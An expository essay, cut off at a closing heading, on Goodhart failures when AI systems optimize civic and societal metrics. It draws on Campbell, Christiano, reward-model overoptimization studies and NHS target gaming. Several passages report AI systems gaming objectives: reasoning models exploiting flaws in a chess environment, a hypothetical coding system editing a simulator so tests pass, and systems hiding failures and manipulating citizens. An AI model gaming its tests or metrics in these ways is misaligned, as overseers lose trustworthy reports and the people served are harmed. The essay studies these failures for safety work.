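# Goodhart failures when societal health metrics become targets for AI optimization

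## Societal health metrics and the difference between watching and targeting them

Societal health metrics are numbers that governments, statistical offices and researchers record to judge how well a society works. Familiar metrics for democracy include voter turnout and the share of survey respondents who say they trust parliament. A newer one is the share of decisions by artificial intelligence (AI) systems that a human has reviewed. These numbers are useful because they tend to move with things that nobody can observe directly, such as whether people still govern themselves. When someone tries to raise the number, that connection can weaken or even reverse, so that the number improves while the thing behind it gets worse. Economists and social scientists have described this problem since the 1970s, usually as Goodhart's law. AI systems increase its scale because they can try far more ways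 of raising a number than a team of people can.

An imaginary city publishes a yearly civic participation score that combines turnout in local elections, comments on planning proposals and signatures on petitions. For ten years officials only read the score. When comments from one district drop by half one year, someone investigates and finds that the notices went out in only one language. Then a new administration connects an AI system to the city's mailing lists and web forms and instructs it to raise the score. Residents comment far more often when the form arrives already filled in and needs a single tap, and five small consultations collect more comments than one large one, so the system uses both methods. Within a year the score is up by a third. Every comment came from a real resident, but the planning department now receives thousands of nearly identical comments, and its staff have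 stopped reading them.

The score is an *indicator* (or metric), a number that someone records regularly to show the state of something no one can observe directly. The *construct* is the thing the indicator stands for, here the residents' say in how the city runs. Officials made *diagnostic use* of the score while they read it to find problems and attached no reward to its value. The instruction to the AI system made the score a *target*, an indicator that some person or system is rewarded for raising or ordered to raise. *Optimization pressure* is how hard and how widely the system searches for ways to raise it. *Gaming* means raising the indicator without improving the construct, and a *Goodhart failure* occurs when optimization weakens or reverses the relation between the two. A target doesn't always lead to a Goodhart failure. If the system had translated the notices, the score and the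 residents' say might well have risen together. The formula was the same before and after the score became a target, so an auditor who checked only the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began to guide policy by monetary aggregates, which are totals of the money in an economy under narrower or broader definitions. They wanted to control inflation and thought they could do so by managing an aggregate. Each country chose the aggregate that had tracked national income most steadily until then. Goodhart had helped estimate such relationships for Britain. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, Hacche recounts that another Bank of England study found equations of this type accurate enough to guide monetary policy, then reconsiders the question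 in light of more recent experience.

By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central banking blog, attributes some of this to the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74. But Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (as repeated in Goodhart, 2006). He was half joking and had only limited observations to support the claim. Some wider support came later from a comparison of developed economies by Andersen (1985). *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports that in this comparison each country's targeted aggregate related to the economy differently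 from the untargeted ones. This isn't clean evidence that people reacted to the targets, because there is more than one kind of Goodhart failure. When someone picks the strongest of several past correlations, its strength is partly due to luck, so some of the decline would have happened even if nobody had reacted.

Goodhart describes two reactions to a target. First, the people the authorities want to steer adjust their behaviour to it. This is the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's point that a change in policy changes the behaviour on which the old relationships rested. Second, the authorities want to show that they have met the target, so they may hold back when they notice someone manipulating the outcome. In the imaginary city, the second reaction probably matters more, because the administration cares a good deal about the score and few residents do.

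The sentence most people know as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing in 1997 about audits of British universities. Writers often conflate the two versions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a paper on how to evaluate automated decision systems, prints Strathern's wording and credits Goodhart. The difference matters because Goodhart described a tendency in statistical relationships, while Strathern's version covers every measure without exception, which is more than the monetary evidence could support. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes the tendency in AI testing, where developers tune models toward a benchmark and the score comes to measure the tuning more than the ability. By the same reasoning, the city's score comes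 to measure how well its outreach system collects taps.

Research on social programmes produced a fuller statement than either of these. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), a paper on how to tell whether a public programme has worked, the American social psychologist Donald Campbell set out what he called "pessimistic laws". He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in 1974. The first law is that the more heavily people rely on a number for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The second is that heavier reliance also makes the number more likely to distort the process it should monitor.

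Police work shows why Campbell needed both. Some American departments were judged by their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes solved. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving the case. This made the rate inaccurate, which better record-keeping might fix. But Campbell also cites the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, who found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The more he confessed to, the better the bargain, so some men probably confessed to crimes they had not committed. This damaged justice itself, and correcting the statistics would not undo it. The city has both problems, since its score no longer shows how much say residents have, and its planners have lost the habit of reading what residents write.

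Campbell's other main illustration is directly about democracy. In Chicago, elaborate precautions protected the vote count, while the census had few safeguards, and those were easy to evade. Yet people in the region distrusted the vote statistics and widely trusted the census, even though it missed many young Black men. Campbell thought they were right. Votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always had reason to tamper with them. Until recently hardly any political decision had depended on the census, and for decades officials had neglected even the constitutional duty to redraw electoral districts after each count. If he is right, what people stand to gain by manipulating an indicator is a better guide to how trustworthy it is than the number of safeguards around it.

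Campbell described his evidence as predominantly anecdotal, and the Chicago comparison relies on reputations rather than measured error rates. He also qualified the laws as applying to "at least" the American scene, and noted that some indicators governments relied on, such as the cost-of-living index, seemed relatively immune. So the laws describe a pressure that institutions can sometimes withstand, and Campbell wanted researchers to study how. He was less hopeful about opinion surveys, because once communities knew that the results would decide the future of local services, he expected campaigns to tell respondents how to answer and efforts comparable to stuffing a ballot box.

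### Gradual disempowerment and the numbers that might reveal it

For most indicators, a Goodhart failure is a local nuisance. Some AI researchers think the stakes could be much higher for indicators of self-government, because of a risk they call *gradual disempowerment*, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. They argue that institutions have served people tolerably well partly because institutions needed them as workers, taxpayers, voters and audiences, and that this need fades if AI systems can do the work more cheaply. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for instance, has less reason to keep its citizens represented than one funded by taxes on their wages. Losses in one area also lead to losses in others. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes people who have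 lost economic power and so can no longer fund the political institutions and culture that might have protected them.

People could lose influence gradually, without anyone seizing power and without any single disaster. They would learn of the loss mainly from metrics, if at all. Economic metrics could include the share of national income that goes to wages and the share of spending decisions that people make themselves. A cultural metric could be the share of what people read and watch that other people made. Political metrics could include how much of a state's revenue depends on its citizens' work and how much legislation officials can draft and interpret without an AI system.

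None of these metrics corresponds exactly to human control. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a sceptic, points out that wages could vanish while people went on owning the capital and receiving the income from it. AI systems could make most of the culture while human customers decided what sold. Even a legislature that leaves the drafting to AI might, on this view, gain effective control, provided that the AI is competent and aligned with the legislators. A falling wage share could therefore cause false alarm. False reassurance is just as easy, since a register can go on listing human shareholders long after they have stopped understanding or steering what their companies do.

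Settling such cases would require an outside reference point, and there isn't an obvious one. A central bank that follows the wrong aggregate eventually finds out, because prices rise. No past society has lost control of its decisions to machines, so there is no record to calibrate the indicators against. Citizens' judgment is the natural check, but it is shaped by the same culture and information that the indicators are meant to monitor. *Policy myopia* gives another reason to distrust that judgment, which is that people may find an AI system's decisions most objective, and so most legitimate, in exactly those fields that are too complex for anyone to verify. The paper offers this as an argument rather than a finding, but if it holds, a survey of trust would give its best readings where human oversight was weakest.

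### Machine learning and easily measured goals

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) is the best-known account of why machine learning would make this worse. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, starts by distinguishing between achieving a goal by searching for what works and achieving it by understanding the problem. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep those that work, or build a model of Bob and search it for whatever influences him. This works for any goal that can be measured easily and soon. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, given the society Bob would like to live in, has to understand the problem instead, because they can't soon measure which attempts succeeded.

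Christiano lists other pairs of a measurable goal and the goal it stands for, such as reducing reported crimes and preventing crime, or improving reported life satisfaction and helping someone live well. Institutions already favour the measurable goal in each pair. Machine learning increases this imbalance because it lets them try a huge number of strategies for goals that give quick feedback, but helps much less with goals that don't. Christiano's account of policing resembles Campbell's example of clearance rates but is much more extreme. In it, complaints fall and people report feeling safer, at first perhaps because streets are safer, but eventually because the system hides failures, suppresses complaints and manipulates citizens.

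Christiano's post *What failure looks like* is a scenario and contains no data, and he says that none of its concerns is new. It contributes an account of why people might not notice the failure. In the scenario, some of the improvement is real, since people get richer for a while and reformers fix the worst proxies as they find them. There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

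### Intent alignment and the request for a number

Much technical work on AI safety aims at intent alignment, which *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* describes as the property of systems that always try to do what their operators want. Christiano's post presents his scenario as what happens if people fail to achieve intent alignment, which might seem to imply that achieving it would solve the problem. Anyone who thinks the danger would remain even with intent alignment needs a separate argument.

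The argument is that each system may do what its operator asks, and the operator asked for a number. Campbell's paper describes a human precedent in Texarkana, where officials paid private contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the pupils the answers to items on the final test. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Most people found this scandalous, but the wording of the contract gave their argument some support. The same defence applies to an AI system that raises the city's participation score, and it is stronger if the administration wanted the score itself, say for an election leaflet. Adding aligned systems for other operators does not help. The police have one that lowers complaints and the planning office has one that speeds up approvals, but even if every system does what its operator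 asks, no operator has asked for residents to keep their say.

The sceptical reply is that this underestimates alignment. An administration that asks for a higher participation score usually wants participation, and a system that understood this would report within weeks that the comments no longer carried any information and suggest something better to count. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues more generally that if developers solve alignment, leaders will have truthful and extremely capable assistants to warn them that their present course ends in catastrophe, and they will have time to act on the warning because the process is slow. Its author guesses that total human disempowerment despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

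The reply looks strong against honest mistakes. A well-meaning office with a candid system should catch the one-tap forms quickly, and the Texarkana contractors would have had to tell their client what they were doing. The reply is weaker when the operator would rather not know. In a passage that tries to build the best case for the other side, the same notes describe a scenario in which people choose AI products that play down bad news and treat warnings from more truthful systems as attacks on their status. Goodhart had seen a mild form of this in authorities who let manipulation pass because they wanted to announce a success.

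It also matters who gets the warning. The sceptic mainly argues that *someone* will stay in control, and the notes grant that power may end up with a small number of officials, executives and owners of capital. They suggest that many oversight problems could be fixed if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. In the imaginary city, only the administration has such an AI. It can report, truthfully and on time, that the score has stopped meaning anything, and the administration can publish the score anyway.

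## How optimization separates a metric from what it measures

An indicator can separate from its construct in several ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. It considers a regulator who cares about a goal, sees only a metric, and keeps whatever scores above a threshold. The paper's examples are wind speeds, school tests and cobras, but an AI system that raises the imaginary city's participation score could separate the score from its construct in any of the four ways.

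### Four routes

Suppose the city tries out 100 consultation formats and adopts the one with the highest participation score. The winner is probably both good and lucky, perhaps because its trial fell in the week of a street festival. Choosing by score selects for luck as well as quality, so the format will score lower in its second year. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart and consider it unavoidable, since every inexact metric contains some noise.

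*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes the metric to values where the old relationship no longer holds. The city's records might cover only consultations with between 50 and 500 comments, where more comments did mean more influence, and include none with 50,000. The relationship may always have flattened at higher numbers, with the analysts fitting a straight line to the part they could see. Or the process may change at some point, because planners who used to read comments start to skim a software summary instead.

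*Causal* Goodhart begins when the city intervenes, instead of only selecting among things that happen anyway as it does in both earlier cases. Residents who have a say come to expect an answer, and people who expect an answer write in. An automated message that promises everyone an answer will therefore bring in comments whether or not residents have any say. Sending out forms that are already filled in raises the count more directly and changes nothing else. Intervening on a cause that the metric and the construct share is less harmful. If neighbourhood associations produce both comments and influence, and the city funds one in every district, both may well rise. But the city can no longer tell from the remaining differences in comments which districts have more influence. All of this can happen without any mistake about how the city works, because the intervention itself changes the relationship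 between the metric and the construct.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. For example, a property developer who knows that planners count supportive comments can organize a few hundred of them, which is the situation Campbell's law describes. Or, if the city pays a contractor per comment, the contractor can split one consultation into five. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a story they treat as possibly untrue, in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras until people started breeding the snakes.

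The routes often occur together, but they need different remedies. Repeating the trial would show that the consultation format did well by luck, but it would not stop the developer.

### Choosing the best of many options

The regressional route can be calculated with a simple model in which the metric is M = G + e. G is the construct, and e is the error, meaning everything that moves the metric without moving the construct. The model assumes that G and e are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The city might be choosing among outreach plans, and it picks the one with the highest M.

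The standard deviation of M is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve lies about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, so the winning plan scores about 3.55 on M. G and e have the same distribution and M adds them equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winning plan therefore scores about 1.77 on G.

With 10,000 plans to choose from, the winner scores about 5.45 on M and 2.72 on G. The extra search raised G, the construct, by 0.95, but it also widened the gap between M and G by the same amount. An official who takes M at face value therefore overestimates G by more than before.

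Half of a high score is real, on average, when the construct and the error have equal variances. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for normal variables centred on zero: the expected value of the construct G, given a score M with error e, is M multiplied by Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(e)). If the error's variance were four times the construct's, only a fifth of a high score would be real. The fraction doesn't depend on how hard anyone searches for a high score, so if this were the only kind of Goodhart failure, more optimization would never make G worse.

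Selecting the plans that score highest on M makes M less informative about G among the plans that remain. In this example, the correlation between M and G is 0.71 across all plans, about 0.30 among the top 1%, and about 0.22 among the top 0.01%. The top-scoring plans are good as a group, but their scores are a poor guide to which of them is best.

### Benign, weak and strong failures

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the outcome above *benign*. As M rises, its correlation with G shrinks towards zero, yet G keeps rising towards its maximum. In a *weak* failure, the expected value of G stays below some level short of its maximum, however high M goes. In a *strong* failure, G falls to its minimum as M rises. The outcome depends on the tail of the error, that is, how quickly large errors become rare.

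Huge errors almost never happen under a normal distribution, which has thin tails, but they are fairly common under a power law. Suppose the error in the city's score is usually small, but occasionally a local petition goes viral abroad and collects a million signatures. An astronomical score then nearly always comes from a viral petition rather than from astronomically engaged residents. If going viral has nothing to do with how much say residents have, the district with the record score is no better than average. As the city selects harder, G rises for a while, peaks, and falls back to the level a random choice would give.

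El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, class such cases as strong Goodhart failures, because M and G are negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi class them as weak, because G returns to its average and goes no lower. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also prove an intermediate case, in which G is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. Past a certain score, G levels off at a fixed value, so further selection neither raises nor lowers it.

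How far a metric can safely be optimized depends on the tails of its error as well as its correlation with what it measures, so the correlation alone is not enough to judge it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when the error has a thick tail, a metric with a correlation of 0.9 may be safe only for selecting the top 49% of options. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal, their rough rule implies that a metric with a correlation of 0.99 would stay informative down to about the top one in 50 billion.

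The analysis so far assumes that the error is independent of the construct, G, which is hard to believe in civic life. Filled-in forms probably inflate the score most in districts where residents have the least say and rarely complain. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze a case like this, in which the error follows a power law and tends to be largest where G is smallest. Selecting for a high M then amounts to selecting for a low G. If b describes how thin the tail is, the expected value of G shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1) as the required score m rises. Doubling the required score cuts the expected G to a quarter when b = 3 and to an eighth when b = 4. A thinner tail makes the expected G fall faster because a large error is then likely only when G is very close to zero.

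Dependence between the true value G and the metric's error e does not by itself produce a strong failure. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that when both are normally distributed and G varies more than e, any correlation between them changes how much of a high score reflects G but leaves the outcome benign. Requiring G to vary more excludes cases where e varies more than G and is so negatively correlated with it that the metric tends to fall as G rises, even before optimization.

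El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a worse case, in which the expected value of G falls without limit. The metric's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of G, and only its tail differs, being thicker where G is lowest. An audit that checked the average and spread of this error would find nothing wrong, even if it examined strong and weak districts separately.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can know in advance which case they are in, because that would require a formal description of the goal that the metric replaces. It concludes that strong failure is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. The first claim is convincing. An analyst can plot the tail of the metric M, but a thick tail could come from the goal G or the error e, and data from before the AI system started are weak evidence about the errors it will find. The second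 claim is a judgment that goes beyond the theorems, which, as the paper acknowledges, cover only specific families of distributions.

### When gaming is cheaper than improving

Selection only involves choosing among existing options, but an AI system that runs an outreach programme also has to decide how to divide its effort. Economists usually trace this problem to Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which analyses workers with several tasks that their employer cannot measure equally well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites it as part of the economic background to the problem of giving AI systems objectives. A calculation with invented numbers shows the mechanism.

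Let M = r + g, where r is real improvement and g is gaming. The system has a fixed budget,

r²/2 + c·g²/2 = 1,

so each further unit of either costs more than the last, and c is the price of gaming relative to the price of improving. To get the highest M, the system spends until one more unit of each would cost the same, which happens when r = c·g. Putting this back into the budget gives r = √(2c/(1+c)) and g = r/c.

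| Price of gaming (c) | Real improvement (r) | Gaming (g) | Metric (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming impossible | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 4.26 | 4.69 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 14.07 | 14.21 |

When the same amount of gaming takes a hundredth of the effort, the metric rises from 2 to about 14.2 and real improvement falls from 1 to about 0.14. In the selection example with normal errors, G only lagged behind M. Here G falls, without any bad luck or hostility, because the system moves its effort to whatever raises the metric most.

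AI could also reduce the effort that real improvement takes, for example by translating the notices as well as filling in the forms. In the last row of the table, real improvement would return to 1 if it took about a seventh of the effort, and it would reach 10 if its effort fell as far as that of gaming. Whether AI makes things worse therefore depends on which falls faster, the effort of gaming or the effort of real improvement. Christiano's point about quick feedback gives some reason to expect the effort of gaming to fall faster, because a filled-in form raises the score the same day, while a better-informed district may take years to affect it.

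The other assumptions also matter: the budget is fixed, a point of gaming counts as much as a point of improvement, and gaming does no harm beyond the effort it wastes. The last assumption is generous, because the one-tap comments also stopped the city's planners from reading comments. The system also optimizes only M, which a human employee seldom does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that contracts between people are usually incomplete too, and that people interpret them using a supporting structure outside the contract. A clerk told to raise the number of comments would probably guess that the city didn't want forged ones. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that could fill such gaps the way people do.

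### Objectives that leave something out

A metric can also cause harm through what it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value, each with a minimum level, and limited resources to supply them. A designer gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the system keeps changing the world to increase the included ones.

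One example is a platform that recommends content. People value its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because they find those easiest to measure.

Suppose the platform starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement and 7 units each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16, and that no amount can fall below zero. As the system trades diversity and well-being for revenue and engagement, the total rises until all four stand at 5, for a total of 20. The objective keeps rising past that point, so the system continues until it reaches about 7.1 units each of revenue and engagement and no diversity or well-being. The total is then about 14.1,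 which is less than at the start. Somebody who checked halfway through would have seen the objective and the total rising together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system converges, every attribute omitted from its objective ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so it would not yet have converged. For example, if raising the participation score takes staff time away from reading comments, and the score omits whether anyone reads them, a system that converges will end with nobody reading them.

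Driving an omitted attribute down to its floor, the lowest level it can reach, need not be disastrous, because that level may be tolerable. Under the main theorem, however, optimization by any method eventually pushes overall value below any given level if two conditions hold. First, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to something impossible or something people would reject, which tends to be true when each attribute matters less the more of it there is. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor. The second condition is more useful in politics, because institutions can sometimes raise a floor. For example, a planning office that must answer every objection in writing cannot stop reading objections altogether, whatever its score rewards.

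Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is to have the system leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are. Gains in the objective are then real gains, but this is difficult because those attributes are numerous and partly unknown. The second is to keep revising the objective so that it always contains whatever people care about most at the margin. This guarantees improvement as long as the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to how quickly people react. If the system might be wasteful, nothing limits the harm it could do between two revisions, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

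### Experiments on reward models

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", a 2022 paper by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, is the standard reference for evidence that, in practice, optimization separates a metric from what it measures. It dates from the GPT-3 period, and its models are tiny by current standards. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that has learned from human comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model's score is a metric, and training the language model to raise that score makes it a target.

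Measuring the damage would normally require many human judgments. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of the human and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, then optimized against a proxy and tracked both scores. One method was to generate n answers and keep the one the proxy rated highest, which is almost exactly the selection example. The other was reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model step by step towards answers that score well.

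The proxy score went up and continued to rise. The gold score went up too, levelled off and then fell. For the first method, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the optimized behaviour has moved from the original behaviour (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning the curve was R = d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues settled on the first formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, then checked it with 60,000, which makes it a real prediction.

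Larger proxies and more training data both made the decline milder. A larger language model did not make it worse, although only two sizes were tested. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning curve to training methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

The fall in G rules out a purely regressional explanation with normal errors, under which G would keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal route. For example, a proxy trained on comparisons that long answers tended to win may keep rewarding length well beyond the point where it helps. They did not expect to see the adversarial route, because their models were too weak to manipulate anything, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could. There are now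 signs of such manipulation. Maier and colleagues describe reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, that were instructed to beat a chess engine and often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they inferred that they couldn't win by legal moves.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove that the real gain from optimizing a proxy grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of two quantities: the amount of optimization, and the logarithm of the number of preference comparisons used to build the proxy. Optimization beyond that logarithm adds no real gain and risks the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. In experiments with a much larger gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained between 97% and 99% of the variation.

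The room for optimization grows slowly with human feedback because it depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If comparisons are the limiting factor, doubling the real gain requires quadrupling that logarithm, which means going from 1,000 comparisons to about a trillion. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the process resembles using a noisy judge to pick the best of a series of independent normal draws, so the simple selection example may be closer to real training than it looks.

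### When a weaker optimizer does better

The March 2026 paper by Marklund and colleagues contains two theorems that seem to conflict. Both concern an AI system that pursues a fixed objective and is judged only by outcomes. The baseline is what the designer could expect from a system that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. Such a system is useless but mostly harmless, because doing serious damage takes competence.

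According to the first theorem, a designer must put an impractically large amount of information into the objective to keep an extremely capable system from doing worse than a safety threshold. Describing one safe outcome is not enough, because that outcome will probably be unattainable and the system will need a series of alternatives. In one example, a power company rewards a coding system for fewer outages and for passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the system loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company can forbid each trick after seeing it, but it can't list them all in advance.

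This theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. Neither people nor current AI systems learn this way. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value and argue that the burden would still be prohibitive, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work.

The second theorem is Goldilocks' Law. However tight the limit on how much information an objective can carry, some objective within that limit lets the system beat the baseline at some level of optimization pressure. The only condition is that some of the harmless baseline policies would turn out better than others. The proof penalizes the system for moving away from the baseline policies. Under light pressure, the system only leans towards the ones the objective favours, and even a crude objective can favour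 the better ones more often than not. In the city, a system that may only choose among consultation formats the staff already use could do some good with the same score that would ruin the consultations if the system designed them from scratch.

This gives some theoretical support for limiting optimization as a safeguard. However, it is an existence result, so it doesn't show whether a city's existing objective is one of the useful ones, or how much optimization pressure would be right. Maier and colleagues also favour a limit, because they think nobody can locate the breaking point in advance.

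### Applying the models to a society

Gao and colleagues had a true score, so they could plot where it began to fall. No government has such a score for self-government, and none of these papers estimates the error in turnout, trust surveys or any other civic indicator. Whether the failure is benign or strong depends on the tail of that error, so the theorems don't yet show which to expect from a given indicator.

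A society may not have a single G, though every model above treats the construct as one quantity that can go up or down. Citizens disagree about what self-government consists of, and some would welcome a change that others regard as a loss. Maier and colleagues note that even one person's choices in experiments systematically violate the consistency rules that a single quantity requires.

However G is defined, the system that optimizes for it may also change it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose suggestions alter its user's preferences and found a strong failure even in a very simple version. Tests on fixed data would have missed this failure. An AI system that writes to citizens every week can similarly change both what they want from their government and how often they say so.

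The models also leave out protections. Most have one optimizer acting on a world that doesn't react, and only Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell include a person who checks the results and changes the objective. A city also has an opposition party, a local newspaper and courts, any of which might notice that 50,000 comments use the same wording.

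## Performance targets in England and the World Bank's business rankings

England's National Health Service (NHS) had plenty of outside scrutiny in the early 2000s, from the press, an opposition party and about 20 regulators and inspectorates. A sizeable minority of its managers still gamed government targets. Waiting times for treatment fell substantially over the same years, and most of the evidence suggests this improvement was real.

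### Targets and star ratings

In 1998 the Treasury began to attach performance targets to the money it gave each department, and in 2001 a unit working for Prime Minister Tony Blair began to track the most important ones. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how health targets fed into a public rating. Every year from 2001 to 2005, each NHS trust, the local body that runs hospitals or ambulances, received between zero and three stars. The rating summarized performance on about 50 kinds of target, with a few key ones counting most.

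Each trust's results were public, and managers of badly rated trusts risked losing their jobs. Managers of well-rated trusts got more independence from central government and could keep some of their surpluses. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror" and describes it as a watered-down version of Soviet production planning.

Trusts supplied much of the data themselves, and nobody audited it systematically. The Audit Commission, which audited NHS spending, spot-checked waiting-list figures at 41 trusts in 2002. It found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three.

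### Three kinds of gaming

Three problems with performance targets were already known from Soviet factories. Planners often based next year's target on this year's output, so managers held back to avoid a harder target, which is called a *ratchet effect*. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A *threshold effect* occurs when everyone faces the same standard. Weak performers have to improve, but strong ones can let their work slip until they only just meet it. An *output distortion* occurs when managers meet a target at the expense of something it leaves out, such as quality. Planners can't easily avoid all three at once. For example, basing each factory's target on its own past results instead of a common standard weakens the threshold effect but strengthens the ratchet effect.

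Hood (2006), in *Gaming in targetworld*, used documents and interviews with senior British officials to identify all three kinds of gaming in Britain's target regime. The health evidence for ratchet effects is thin and comes mainly from cost targets in the 1990s. There is more evidence for the other two, especially from ambulance services.

From 1996, ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some trusts managed only 40%. After this became a key target for the star ratings in 2002–03, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. Bevan and Hood point out a threshold effect, in which trusts aimed to meet the 75% target but not to exceed it. Critics also alleged that some trusts had moved their depots from the countryside into towns, where the same number of ambulances could reach more people in time. People who lived far from a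 town would then have waited longer.

Worse, inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit. If a trust records times honestly, the number of responses should decline fairly smoothly from one minute to the next, with some noise. In some trusts it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply. This spike is strong evidence of altered records because crews already drive to such emergencies as fast as they can. Faster ambulances would have shifted the whole distribution towards shorter times, and probably would not have produced a cluster of arrivals at exactly eight minutes.

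Trusts also had some freedom over which calls to count. The proportion of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Because of quirks in the classification rules, some patients in urgent need got a lower priority than less serious cases that fell into the targeted category.

The target for emergency departments was that patients should spend no more than four hours there. The proportion who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming in. The distribution of times peaked at four hours, though much less sharply than ambulance times did at eight minutes. This peak is harder to interpret because emergency department staff can see the deadline coming and can really finish treating someone after three hours and fifty minutes. The peak shows that the deadline influenced their decisions, but not whether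 those decisions were good for patients.

Other evidence shows that some hospitals met the target in ways that didn't help. They cancelled operations and brought in extra staff while performance was being measured. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until the department could be sure of seeing them within four hours, which may have made those ambulances slower to reach other people. A related target said that emergency patients must get a hospital bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals responded by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds.

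Surveys of patients are a useful check on the official figures because patients had no target to meet. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were seen that quickly. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the survey figure 77%. Patients may misremember, or count from a different moment than the hospital does. But if the official figures had been entirely made up, the survey figure would have had no obvious reason to rise by eight points.

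The clearest harm came from an output distortion. One large hospital met its target for seeing new eye patients quickly by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and a parliamentary committee thought the true number was probably higher. The hospital's figures for new patients could have been accurate throughout. The effort model in the previous section predicts this kind of shift towards work that has a target.

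Bevan and Hood estimate from such studies that between 7% and 33% of organizations gamed their targets. They conclude that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, because nobody had checked systematically. Comparing England with its neighbours gives a better answer for one target, the waiting time for planned operations.

### Waiting times in England and Scotland

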